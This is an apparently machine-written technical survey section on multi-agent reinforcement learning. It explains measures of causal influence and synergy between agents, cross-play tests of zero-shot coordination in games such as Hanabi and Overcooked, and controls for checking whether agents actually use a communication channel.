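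In recordings from Cleanup, one agent gained influence by moving only when it was going after an apple and standing still otherwise. When it moved, a second agent could tell that there was an apple outside its own field of view, and changed its plans.

### Influence that depends on the situation

One robot's choices may matter to another only when the two are close. In *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot that strongly influences another when it is nearby and heading towards it, but has little influence when it is far away and out of the other's path. An average over a whole episode can hide this. If robot A has 0.53 bits of influence on robot B at the charging point but none elsewhere, and they meet there in 5 per cent of steps, the average is 0.027 bits. In a version of their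 experiment where agents sent messages, Jaques and colleagues found that an agent's influence was above its own average in fewer than 10 per cent of steps.

Pooling data from different situations can hide influence completely. Suppose B copies A 90 per cent of the time in an empty aisle and does the opposite 90 per cent of the time in a busy one, and the aisle is busy half the time. B then matches A half the time overall, so the pooled mutual information is 0, although it is 0.53 bits in each situation.

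Du and colleagues therefore calculate influence separately for each state s of the acting agent i, as the mutual information between its action and the next state of another agent j:

I(Sʲ at t+1; Aⁱ at t | Sⁱ at t = s)

They calculate the mutual information as if agent i picked its actions uniformly at random. Otherwise, the result would depend on how often agent i chooses each action. If A in the copying example chose 1 in 90 per cent of cases instead of half, the mutual information would fall from 0.53 to 0.21 bits, even though B's rule for responding had not changed. If A always chose 1, it would be 0. Assuming random actions shows how much A could influence B, which may be much more than A does in normal play.

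The measure also counts purely physical effects. If one robot shoves another, it changes the other's next position even if the other's policy does not respond. Whether such effects should count depends on the research question. For studying coordination between policies, it is better to measure influence on the other agent's next action.

Du and colleagues added their measure to the reward of MADDPG agents, so these learners also had central critics. In a predator-prey task with three, four or five predators, the agents earned more than either ordinary MADDPG agents or agents with the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues, though the advantage was small with four predators. With five predators, performance dropped when the researchers calculated influence from the agents' past actions instead of random ones.

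### Information that agents carry only jointly

All the measures so far compare agents in pairs, so they miss dependence that appears only when three or more agents are considered together. Suppose robots A and B each choose the left or right aisle by coin toss, and robot C goes to charge if they chose different aisles and to load parcels if they chose the same one. Neither A's choice nor B's helps predict what C will do on its own, but together they determine what C will do. C's rule is called exclusive-or, and information that several sources carry only jointly is called synergy.

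| How C chooses | Information from A alone | Information from B alone | Information from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| C copies A and ignores B | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit (unique to A) |
| A and B always choose the same aisle, and C follows them | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit (redundant) |
| C charges if A and B differ | 0 | 0 | 1 bit (synergistic) |

Partial information decomposition splits the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts: one unique to each source, one redundant and one synergistic. The busy aisle is another example of synergy, since B's action depends on A's action and the state of the aisle together.

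### Language models in a guessing game

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in groups of ten agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In each round, every agent guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents didn't know the other guesses or the size of the group, and learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. If all the agents follow the same strategy, they lower and then raise their guesses together, so a group has to develop different roles to succeed reliably.

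These agents were not trained together. Their networks stayed fixed, and they adapted only through the record of earlier rounds in their prompts. The study can therefore show how to test for synergy, but not what agents learn from a shared history of rewards.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received only the rules and the advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. In the persona condition, each agent also received a description of a person to play. In the third condition, agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might guess. To avoid spurious results from short games, Riedl reduced each guess to high or low before calculating any information, and used three main tests:

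- The whole-group test measures how well the group's current error predicts its next error, and subtracts what each agent's guess predicts by itself. A positive result indicates synergy. The test can miss synergy if agents carry the same information, because it subtracts that information once per agent.
- The pair test measures the synergy in two agents' current guesses about their next guesses, and takes the median over all pairs.
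- The triple test measures how much three agents' guesses reveal about the group's next error, and whether they reveal more than the best pair among them.

Riedl compared the results with those from shuffled data. Small p-values in the last two rows of the table mean that the typical group's result was higher than expected from shuffling.

| | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
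|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pair synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Whole-group synergy (p-value) | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Information in triples about the next error (p-value) | 0.974 | 0.846 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Triples of agents carried clear information about where the group was heading only when the agents had been told to think about the others. Even then, three agents revealed no more than the best pair among them, so there was no sign of synergy that required all three.

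The evidence for synergy is less secure than the smallest p-values suggest. When groups were tested individually, only about 3.5 per cent passed the whole-group test at the 5 per cent level, no more than expected by chance. The results also depend on the baseline, because all ten agents respond to the same feedback, which is a common cause like the prey in the hunt. When Riedl divided guesses into three levels instead of two and removed only steady trends over time, the plain and persona groups showed pair synergy (p = 0.0004 and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶) and the third condition did not (p = 0.991). When Riedl instead compared the groups with simulated agents that each searched for the number on their own, only the third condition showed synergy (p = 0.025). This second baseline is more informative because it accounts for how agents would respond to the feedback if they ignored each other.

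Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy, measured over the first ten rounds, predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014 for the interaction). Riedl interprets this to mean that a group needs both different contributions and a common direction, though the evidence is a correlation from a single task.

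### Giving influence a sign

None of these measures shows whether influence helps or harms anyone. A partner that does the opposite of A 90 per cent of the time gives the same 0.53 bits as one that copies A that often. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence may not be cooperative. In one of their tests, an agent could open a box in which another was trapped. Agents with the influence reward opened it in 88 per cent of episodes, and ordinary agents never did. Opening the box helped the trapped agent, but if the action had instead locked a free agent in, the same reward might have encouraged it.

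A follow-up paper, *Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces* (Barton, Waytowich and Asher, 2018), defines collaboration as the amount of causal influence between agents and proposes adding it to the training signal. This report calls such influence only coordination. Barton and colleagues expect that agents trained to maximize influence would oscillate endlessly in reaction to each other and neglect the task.

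Comparing each agent's return with and without the influence can show whether it helps or harms that agent. In the copying example, without the influence, B still chooses each action half the time but no longer responds to A, so the share of matching actions falls from 90 to 50 per cent. How this changes the returns depends on the payoffs. In the games below, both agents get 0 if their actions differ.

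| Payoffs if the actions match | Effect of the influence on A | Effect on B | Effect on the joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| −1 for A, 1 for B | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| −1 for each | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

The influence is 0.53 bits in all three games. It benefits both agents in the first, benefits B at A's expense in the second, and harms both in the third.

For trained agents, the comparison could go as follows:

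1. Run test episodes as usual and record each agent's return.
2. Run them again from the same starting states. A acts as before, but B's network receives, in place of A's actual action, one drawn at random from those A tends to take in that situation. On average, B then follows the second distribution in the formula of Jaques and colleagues.
3. Subtract the second set of returns from the first, separately for each agent.

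Measuring A's influence on B is simplest if A's action is a separate input to B's network. If B sees A on a screen, the researcher has to alter the image, and B may then play badly just because the image is unfamiliar. The pendulum in the predator experiment carries the same risk.

Changing A's action instead of what B receives would mix A's direct contribution to the joint return with the effect of its influence on B. If A picks up an apple, for example, the joint return rises even if B takes no notice. *MAGIC* (2026), a training method, changes the action and predicts how the teammates' future would have differed. It then uses an estimate of the team's advantage to set how much of that influence to reward. This indicates whether the influence helps or harms the team as a whole, but in a mixed-motive game, researchers would still need each agent's return separately.

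## Pairing agents from separate training runs

Two agents trained together can influence each other and raise their joint return, yet still fail with every other partner. During training they may settle on habits that no other agent could predict. Pairing them with separately trained agents can reveal this problem, which tests of the original pair never do.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al.) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each pick one of ten levers at the same time, without communicating. They get a reward only if they pick the same lever, and the reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

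A pair that trains together settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1.0, say the third, and so reaches the best possible outcome, unlike the learners in the climbing game. A pair in another run may settle on the seventh, which is just as good. Because nothing distinguishes the nine levers from each other, agents from different runs match about one time in nine, for an expected reward of 0.11. The lever that pays 0.9 is the only one that stands out, so two agents that have not trained together earn 0.9 every time if both choose it for that reason.

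The 0.9 lever is a safe choice only if the partner might choose it too. Suppose the partner picks it with probability q and otherwise picks one of the others at random. The average reward is then 0.9q for choosing the 0.9 lever and (1 − q)/9 for choosing any particular 1.0 lever, so the 0.9 lever is better once q exceeds about 0.11. But agents trained only to maximise the reward with their own partner never pick the 0.9 lever, so an agent that picks it earns nothing when paired with them.

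Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, randomly relabels the game for each player in every training episode without changing the rules. In the lever game, this shuffles the nine equal levers, so a habit such as "pick the third" scores only 0.11 on average in training too. The 0.9 lever keeps its label, and agents learn to choose it.

### Self-play, cross-play and the matrix

An agent's self-play score is its score with the partner it trained with, and its cross-play score is its score with partners from other training runs. In much of this research, one network controls both players during training, so the two players do not learn independently.

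Suppose that all players receive the same reward, and that run i produces a policy for each of two roles, πᵢ¹ and πᵢ². The cross-play matrix lists the expected return J for every combination:

X_ij = J(πᵢ¹, πⱼ²)

The diagonal holds the self-play scores. For two different runs, researchers average both ways of assigning the roles, (X_ij + X_ji)/2. With S runs, the overall scores are

- self-play: SP = (1/S) · Σᵢ X_ii
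- cross-play: XP = 1/(S(S − 1)) · Σ_{i≠j} X_ij

Four invented runs of the lever game could give this matrix:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 (third lever) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 2 (third lever) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 3 (seventh lever) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Run 4 (0.9 lever) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Here SP is 0.975 and XP is 0.17. The block of ones in the corner shows that runs 1 and 2 follow the same convention. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) defines a convention as a collection of mutually compatible strategies, and finds conventions by grouping runs whose rows are similar. This grouping works less well if the players must take different roles but aren't told which to take, because two agents with the same habits may then clash.

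Low entries can also come from weak players. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, therefore divide by the self-play scores:

s(A, B) = (X_AB + X_BA)/(X_AA + X_BB)

If two pairs of agents earn 20 with their own partners and 20 when they swap partners, their similarity is 1, even if better pairs earn 200. In one layout of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup, the trained pairs fell into three groups by this measure. Ni and colleagues had varied the rewards during training to get diverse partners, so different seeds alone might not have produced three groups.

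The gap can be very large in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Hu and colleagues trained twelve models with an existing method, which averaged 23.97 out of 25 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. One agent hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but an agent from another run took the hint as an instruction to play the second card. Randomly relabelling the colours raised the average cross-play score to 15.32, and it rose to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which of their cards were playable.

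A mean cross-play score can hide large differences between pairings. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich et al.) reports a mean of 4.02 for ordinary independent PPO in Hanabi but a median of 0.12, because most pairings failed almost completely and a few did well.

A drop in score also doesn't show what the convention was. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, look for conventions in the play itself. For each card played in Hanabi, they calculate the probability of failure from the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. The convention gap is the average predicted failure rate minus the actual rate. They measured it for five levels of agents, the first trained to take past actions literally and each later one allowed to infer more from them. The gap rose from 1.6 to 21.7 percentage points across the levels, and in human games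 it was 26.2. It does not measure skill, since humans had a larger gap than the fifth-level agents but averaged 18.52 points per game, compared with the agents' 24.16. A positive gap also doesn't prove that there is a convention, because a partner that simply tends to hint playable cards produces a positive gap too.

Agents trained separately can still develop compatible habits. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that simulated drivers from five training runs did about as well with drivers from the other runs as with their own training partners.

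### Incompatible conventions or conflicting interests

Strangers in the lever game fail although their rewards are identical, so a low cross-play score is not evidence of conflict. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, compare games in which two players must choose the same option, B or S. Each cell gives the first player's payoff and then the second's:

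| Game | Both choose B | Both choose S | Different choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Asymmetric bargaining | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

In a pure coordination game, neither player cares which option they both choose, as long as they match. In the bargaining game, B gives a higher total payoff and S gives a more equal split. If one developer trains an agent to maximise the total and another trains an agent for equality, the agents may choose differently and both get nothing.

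Stastny and colleagues tested agents trained with two algorithms designed to produce cooperation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game, which each have one obvious cooperative outcome, separately trained agents usually still cooperated. In two bargaining games, cross-play was somewhat worse than self-play if both agents had been trained toward the same idea of a good joint outcome, and much worse if their ideas differed. Agents with conflicting interests can therefore do well in cross-play, even though agents with identical interests sometimes fail.

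To identify the cause of a low cross-play score, a researcher can start with the self-play scores. If these are also low, the agents may be unskilled or may have learned to defect. If they are high, the researcher can then compare each agent's return under the two conventions. Suppose one agent in the lever game always picks the third lever and the other always picks the seventh. If either switches to the other's lever, both earn 1.0, so their conventions are incompatible but their interests don't conflict. In the bargaining game, suppose the first player chooses B and the second chooses S. If the second switches, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If the first switches, both get 2. Each would rather the other switched, so their interests conflict as well.

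Stastny and colleagues also built agents that could change their idea of a good outcome when they met a partner with a different one. The two agents then failed to coordinate only if they had no acceptable idea in common. But a flexible agent always gave way to an inflexible one.

### Whether different seeds are a fair test

Cross-play is meant to show how well agents from unrelated developers would work together, but researchers usually run one program with different random seeds. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski and colleagues tested whether this practice hides failures. They used Other-Play with independent PPO in Yokai, a cooperative card game, and created 22 implementations by varying details such as network type, learning-rate schedule and weight initialisation. They trained each implementation with eight seeds, producing 176 policies, and discarded eleven implementations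 whose average self-play score was below 5.

Among the remaining eleven, partners from the same implementation but different seeds averaged 4.89 (95 per cent confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17), and partners from different implementations averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94). The difference is not meaningful, so using different seeds was an adequate substitute for using different implementations here. The study covers one game, one learning algorithm and one method for coordinating with strangers. A single team also chose all the variations, and developers working from a written description might differ in ways that this team did not think of.

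Agents that coordinate well across seeds can still coordinate poorly with partners that learned by a different method. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) studies the bonus for random choices that many algorithms include. It proves that, for a simple form of learning, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same joint policy, so self-play and cross-play scores are equal. In Hanabi tests reported in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), a larger bonus raised independent PPO's score across seeds from 15.63 to 24.43. But when paired with bots trained on records of human games, the agents with the larger bonus scored 11.64, slightly below the 13.60 of ordinary independent PPO.

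### Learning which conventions are interchangeable

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, such as the 120 ways to permute the five colours in Hanabi. Muglich and colleagues' method learns a broader set of relabellings, which need not preserve the game's rules. It trains several good policies, searches for ways to relabel observations and actions that keep those policies' returns high, and then trains new agents to work with relabelled versions of their partners.

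| Hanabi training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| With the 120 known symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| With 11 learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 |

The results were much weaker in one layout of Overcooked V2, a harder version of the kitchen game. Cross-play rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play fell from 162 to 28. The gap narrowed mostly because agents did worse with the partners they trained with.

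Relabelling can't resolve every ambiguity. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two levers and two rounds. If the players match in the first round, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Each rule works however the levers are labelled, but a player who repeats won't match a partner who switches.

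### Steering a partner towards a better convention

ConventionPlay trains agents to work out which conventions a partner can follow. Sriraman and colleagues proceed in four steps:

1. They train agents that each follow one fixed convention.
2. They group these agents by convention, using the cross-play matrix.
3. They train adaptive partners that can each follow some of the conventions but not all.
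4. They train the final agent with both the fixed and the adaptive partners.

The final agent tries a better convention first and gives way if the partner doesn't follow. In a repeated matching game, it did this for three to six steps with a partner committed to the worst convention, while most other methods gave way within one to three. The table shows normalised returns where every convention had a different value:

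| Task | Partner | ConventionPlay | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | Fixed | 36.6 | 37.4 |
| | Adaptive | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Meeting at a landmark | Fixed | 60.6 | 56.5 |
| | Adaptive | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| Assembling an object | Fixed | 44.7 | 44.3 |
| | Adaptive | 53.7 | 14.5 |

Sriraman and colleagues summarise the results by saying that ConventionPlay scored 10 to 50 per cent higher with adaptive partners and 0 to 5 per cent lower with fixed ones. The loss was larger in an assembly task where only some conventions were better than others (74.3 against 81.3). The adaptive partners in the table came from the same kind of procedure as those in training, which favours ConventionPlay, but it also did better with hand-written adaptive partners.

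### Coding agents that write policies for strangers

Language models can reason about an unknown partner before the game starts, but they don't always do it well. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) tested this in a game where Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. She can signal with a lamp for free or pay 5 to let him see the animal. The team earns 10 for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. If Bob is equally likely to read the lamp either way and always guesses, using the lamp earns 0 on average, while showing him the animal guarantees 5. Yet Gemini 3 Pro decided that "on" naturally meant cat, and GPT-5.2 decided that it meant dog.

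Chirra and colleagues obtained much better results with newer models that wrote policies as programs and revised them over up to two hours. The models had no access to programs from other runs, but they were told to write one that would work with unknown partners. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote alternative partners to test its program with. Each of the six runs per model started afresh with a differently worded prompt, and the finished programs played without further help from the model. These are not reinforcement learning agents in the usual sense, since the model's weights never change.

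Across six layouts of Overcooked V2, the best of four earlier methods scored between 6 and 112 in cross-play, while the best coding agents scored between 137 and 218. In the nine-card version of Yokai with perfect memory, programs written by GPT-6 Astra scored 7.3 with each other, compared with 4.8 for Other-Play. Programs written by different models also worked well together.

Hanabi was harder for them. In the table, "written conventions" means that the model received a description of a system used by human players and the scripted Will-Hanabi bot. The hybrid is a neural network that learned in self-play while partly imitating a program written by GPT-6 Astra.

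| Method | Self-play | Other runs | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO, large random-choice bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, written conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid, written conventions | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The coding agents may benefit from having learned from similar text, which may lead them to use the same conventions. Chirra and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six Overcooked layouts, and coding agents also did well in cross-play on two layouts designed for the study. These results make memorised solutions an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out shared habits from pretraining. The instructions also mattered. When asked for the highest self-play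 score instead, the more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play.

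## Testing whether agents use a communication channel

A communication channel lets agents send messages that affect rewards only through how the receivers respond. At each step, an agent picks a message as well as an action, and the others receive the message as an extra input. In most of these experiments, the messages have no meaning at first, and the agents may never learn to use them.

### What a change in reward shows

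The most common test is to train agents with and without a channel and compare their rewards. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, accept a rise in reward as evidence that agents make some use of the channel, but they call it a coarse measure. The evidence is weaker still if the two groups of agents differ in other ways, which they often do because a channel usually adds network parameters.

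In *Fully Independent Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Pina, De Silva and colleagues (2024) varied network size and communication separately, including for independent Q-learners that shared no parameters. In a video-game combat task, adding a channel brought no significant improvement over enlarging the networks. Testing only small networks could therefore have made communication look necessary in that task when it was not. In the other task, four predators hunted two prey and lost reward whenever one predator tried to catch prey alone. Larger networks without a channel did not help there, and only agents with a channel earned positive rewards.

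If adding a channel doesn't change the agents' reward, they may still be using it. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if they match. Without a channel, they can learn to choose 0 every time. With a channel, they might instead learn that one agent tosses a coin and announces the result, and the other follows. Both pairs always earn 1, but the second pair depends entirely on its messages to match.

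### Signalling and listening

Lowe and colleagues divide communication into two behaviours:

- Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does.
- Positive listening means that at least one message changes what the receiver does, compared with an input of zeros in its place.

*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand". A single message with a tiny effect is enough to meet it, so researchers also measure how strong each behaviour is. For signalling, they often use speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. This measure misses messages about other things, such as what the sender has just seen.

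In the matching game, let the sender toss a coin, announce its move truthfully and then make it. The results depend on the receiver:

| Receiver | Signalling | Listening | Mean reward for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 1 bit | 0 | 0.5 |
| Does what the message says | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |
| Does the opposite | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

With the random receiver, the sender reveals everything about its move, but the reward is the same as it would be without messages. The last row shows that listening can also be harmful.

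### Causal influence of communication

To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues propose the causal influence of communication (CIC). It resembles the influence measure of Jaques and colleagues, with the sender's message in place of its action:

1. Generate a test game and hold fixed everything the receiver observes except the message.
2. Set the message to each possible value m in turn, and record the receiver's probability of each action, p(a | m).
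3. Multiply by the sender's probability of sending m in this game, which gives p(a, m) = p(a | m) · p(m). Add these up over all messages to get p(a).
4. Compute the mutual information, Σ p(a, m) · log[p(a, m) / (p(a) · p(m))], over all actions and messages.
5. Average the result over many games.

For the random receiver in the table, each of the four combinations has probability 0.25, which equals p(a) · p(m), so every logarithm is 0. For the receiver that follows the message, two combinations have probability 0.5 and the others never occur, so the result is 2 × 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit.

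Step 2 requires an intervention, but *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures listening by how well a classifier can predict an agent's actions from the messages it receives. Two predators that react to the same prey could pass this test without listening to each other, like the two agents that watched the same lamp.

Influence should also be calculated for each situation before averaging, because pooling different situations can hide it, as with the busy and empty aisles. Instantaneous coordination, a measure from Jaques and colleagues, pools all games and then computes the mutual information between one agent's message and the other's next action. Lowe and colleagues point out that if payoffs change at random in every game, this measure would be 0 even for a receiver that always gives its best reply to a truthfully announced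 move. Jaques and colleagues found high instantaneous coordination in their experiments only when they restricted the analysis to moments of at least average influence.

CIC can also miss listening. If the sender always sends the same message in a given situation, CIC is 0 even if the receiver would respond strongly to a different message. Giving all messages equal weight in step 3, as Du and colleagues do for actions, avoids this, but as with their method, the result may exceed the influence in normal play.

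The basic version also covers only the receiver's next action. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended it by comparing the receiver's action probabilities given all earlier messages with an estimate of those probabilities without them. They also tested how messages affect longer stretches of behaviour. In their Treasure Hunt game, one agent can easily find treasure at the bottom of a tunnel but can't reach it, and the other can reach it but has to search. In a typical successful run, the researchers replaced the messages with the symbol most closely associated with one tunnel. The second agent then got close to the bottom of that tunnel in 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when they didn't change the messages.

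### Signals that nobody uses

Lowe and colleagues measured CIC in what they call matrix communication games. Two agents, whose interests only partly coincide, see both players' payoff tables. One agent, picked at random, sends a message, the other replies, and then both act at the same time. Games with two, four and eight actions per player had four, six and ten possible messages, respectively. The agents learned with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes choices more likely when they lead to higher rewards.

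When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, the agents did not learn to communicate. They each settled on one action or, if their interests were opposed, cycled between actions. The researchers then drew new payoffs at random each round to make the other player's move harder to predict, and the agents appeared to communicate. In games with two actions, speaker consistency was 0.187, compared with 0.001 for random messages. Messages were also less random, and particular symbols matched particular concepts more closely, both of which are commonly used as signs of communication.

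The receivers, however, hardly reacted to the messages. The formula above would give a CIC of 0 for a message without effect, but the values Lowe and colleagues report have a minimum equal to the natural logarithm of the number of messages. Average CIC exceeded this minimum by 0.022 with two actions, 0.005 with four and 0.000 with eight.

The researchers also retrained the agents under other conditions, including one in which a random symbol replaced every message before either agent saw it, so the messages could not have helped them. Speaker consistency in the table is in natural-logarithm units. A sender that fully revealed a choice between two equally likely actions would score 0.69.

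| Training | Speaker consistency, 2 actions | Reward, 2 actions | Speaker consistency, 8 actions | Reward, 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 1.43 | 0.54 | 1.12 |
| Messages scrambled | 0.20 | 1.42 | 0.60 | 1.13 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.17 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 1.07 |
| Separate network for messages | 0.03 | 1.41 | 0.02 | 1.12 |

The differences in reward were within the margin of error. Signalling was just as strong when no message got through, and it persisted even when the agents received no training in what to send.

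Lowe and colleagues trace this to the network's design, in which an agent's action and message came from the same hidden layers. Choosing good actions requires a last hidden layer in which a linear rule can separate situations that call for different actions. The message output applies another linear rule to the same layer, so even with random weights it tends to produce different messages for different actions. When actions and messages came from separate networks, the signalling nearly vanished for two and eight actions, though some remained for four (0.12, down from 0.51).

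The receivers had little reason to use this accidental information. The researchers trained other networks to predict a player's move, and these were almost as accurate without that player's message, because the payoff tables already provided most of the same information. In a repeated version of the game, where the agents had a different learning algorithm and a memory of five rounds, players also sent informative messages that the receivers didn't use. Lowe and colleagues think this could happen wherever a network uses the same layers to produce actions and messages, but they don't claim that it is common.

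### Controls and what they rule out

Several controls are needed to show that agents use the content of each other's messages. The table shows what each control rules out if agents earn less reward under it than with their normal messages.

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Train new agents without a channel, but keep the network size equal by feeding in zeros | A larger network accounts for the gain |
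| Remove the channel from trained agents | The agents ignore the channel |
| Scramble the messages by replacing each with a random symbol | Any symbol would do |
| Substitute messages from other episodes | Any realistic message would do, whatever it is about |
| Let each agent hear only its own messages | The agents benefit only from hearing themselves |

*Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (2025) uses the zeros in this way, but for an observation of the whole population instead of a message. In the Treasure Hunt, Eccles and colleagues trained 50 pairs without a channel and took the best final reward, 13, as a ceiling for agents that don't communicate. Only 28 per cent of ordinary pairs with a channel exceeded it, but 94 per cent did when they added training terms that encouraged signalling and listening.

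Removing the channel only after training is a less reliable test. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, so replacing messages with zeros can disrupt an agent even if the messages never contained anything useful. Even when performance drops because useful messages are missing, that doesn't show that the task requires a channel. In the matching game, the pair that relies on coin tosses would drop from 1 to 0.5, although agents trained without a channel can score 1. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), policies optimised with messages scored 982 without them instead of 2,527 on one simulated robot, and lost nothing on another. The paper acknowledges that only training without messages would show whether a task needs them.

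A small loss in performance may be due to chance. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) reports that replacing all messages with a constant lowered the success rate from 89.4 to 88.6 per cent, and cites this as confirmation that the agents actively use the messages. If the test episodes were independent, a difference this small would need about 12,000 episodes per condition to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

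Yoshida and Taniguchi (2025), in *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, combined several controls for independent learners without parameter sharing. In one game, two agents must each pick left or right, and only one of them can see which is correct. A correct choice earns 1 and a wrong one loses 0.1, so the pair can earn 2 if the informed agent communicates the answer, but only 1.45 on average if the other agent guesses. Agents that learned messages by predicting observations from them came close to 2, about as much as agents that saw each other's observations directly. Replacing the learned messages with either random symbols or zeros significantly reduced performance. Because random symbols also caused a drop, it can't be explained entirely by the agents' unfamiliarity with zeros.

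Random symbols may still form combinations that the receiver has never received before. Using messages from other episodes avoids this problem, as in a recent study of language models. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) gave each of two models one of the two facts needed to answer a science question. The models exchanged vectors through a channel that the researchers had trained with supervision, rather than one that emerged from reward. The receiver answered 72.6 per cent of questions correctly without messages, 80.8 per cent with the right messages and 46.8 per cent with messages from other questions. The 34-point drop from right to wrong messages is strong evidence that the receiver uses their content, but it overstates the value of the channel, which raised accuracy by 8.2 points compared with no messages.

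*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) splits the total effect of a channel into the effect of receiving a message from another problem and the further effect of receiving the right message instead. For a small Qwen model on school maths problems, the channel lowered accuracy by only 1.00 point. A message from another problem lowered it by 6.17 points, and switching to the right message raised it by 5.17. For a larger Qwen model on competition problems, the channel raised accuracy by 10.00 points, but 8.13 of these remained when the message came from another problem. That test had only 40 problems, so the split is uncertain.

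Zhang and Emu also replaced the sender's message with one the receiver generated itself using the same amount of computation. On the school problems, the small model did about as well with its own message, so adding a second agent had no clear benefit. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) instead controls for extra computation by letting the receiver revise its answer without any message. *Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents* (2026) studies agents that can hear themselves, and separately switches off their ability to hear themselves and their ability to hear others. The same control would be useful for the predators of Pina and colleagues, each of which also received its own message because its message network would otherwise have had nothing to learn from.

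### Success without a shared meaning

Agents can pass all these tests and still disagree about what a signal means. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which a sender sees the state of the environment and a receiver must choose the one action that earns a reward. Neither sees what the other sees or does, and they regularly swap roles. A pair can therefore develop one code for when A sends and another for when B sends. For example, B may correctly choose action 1 when A sends a certain signal, while A would choose action 2 when B sends the same signal.

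Every group learned to earn the full reward, including those with mismatched codes. But agents from the mismatched groups could not learn to coordinate with a new partner, even over thousands more episodes. Agents always shared a code when at least three trained together and each played with all the others. As with the conventions in Hanabi, testing the original pair would not have revealed the problem.

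## What a communication channel does to cooperation and competition

An agent that profits from a partner's mistakes has a reason to send misleading messages, and the partner then has a reason to ignore them. A channel's effect on the agents' returns therefore depends on how closely their interests align. Game theorists worked out some of the limits this places on communication long before researchers trained neural networks to communicate.

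### How much free messages can convey

Game theorists call communication cheap talk when sending a message carries no penalty and the messages aren't binding. Suppose robot A can see the amount of work θ waiting in an aisle and robot B can't, and θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A sends a message, and B then chooses how much time y to spend in the aisle. B's loss is (y − θ)², which is smallest when y equals θ. A's loss is (y − θ − b)², which is smallest when B stays longer than that by an amount b, known as the bias. In this example, b is 0.1.

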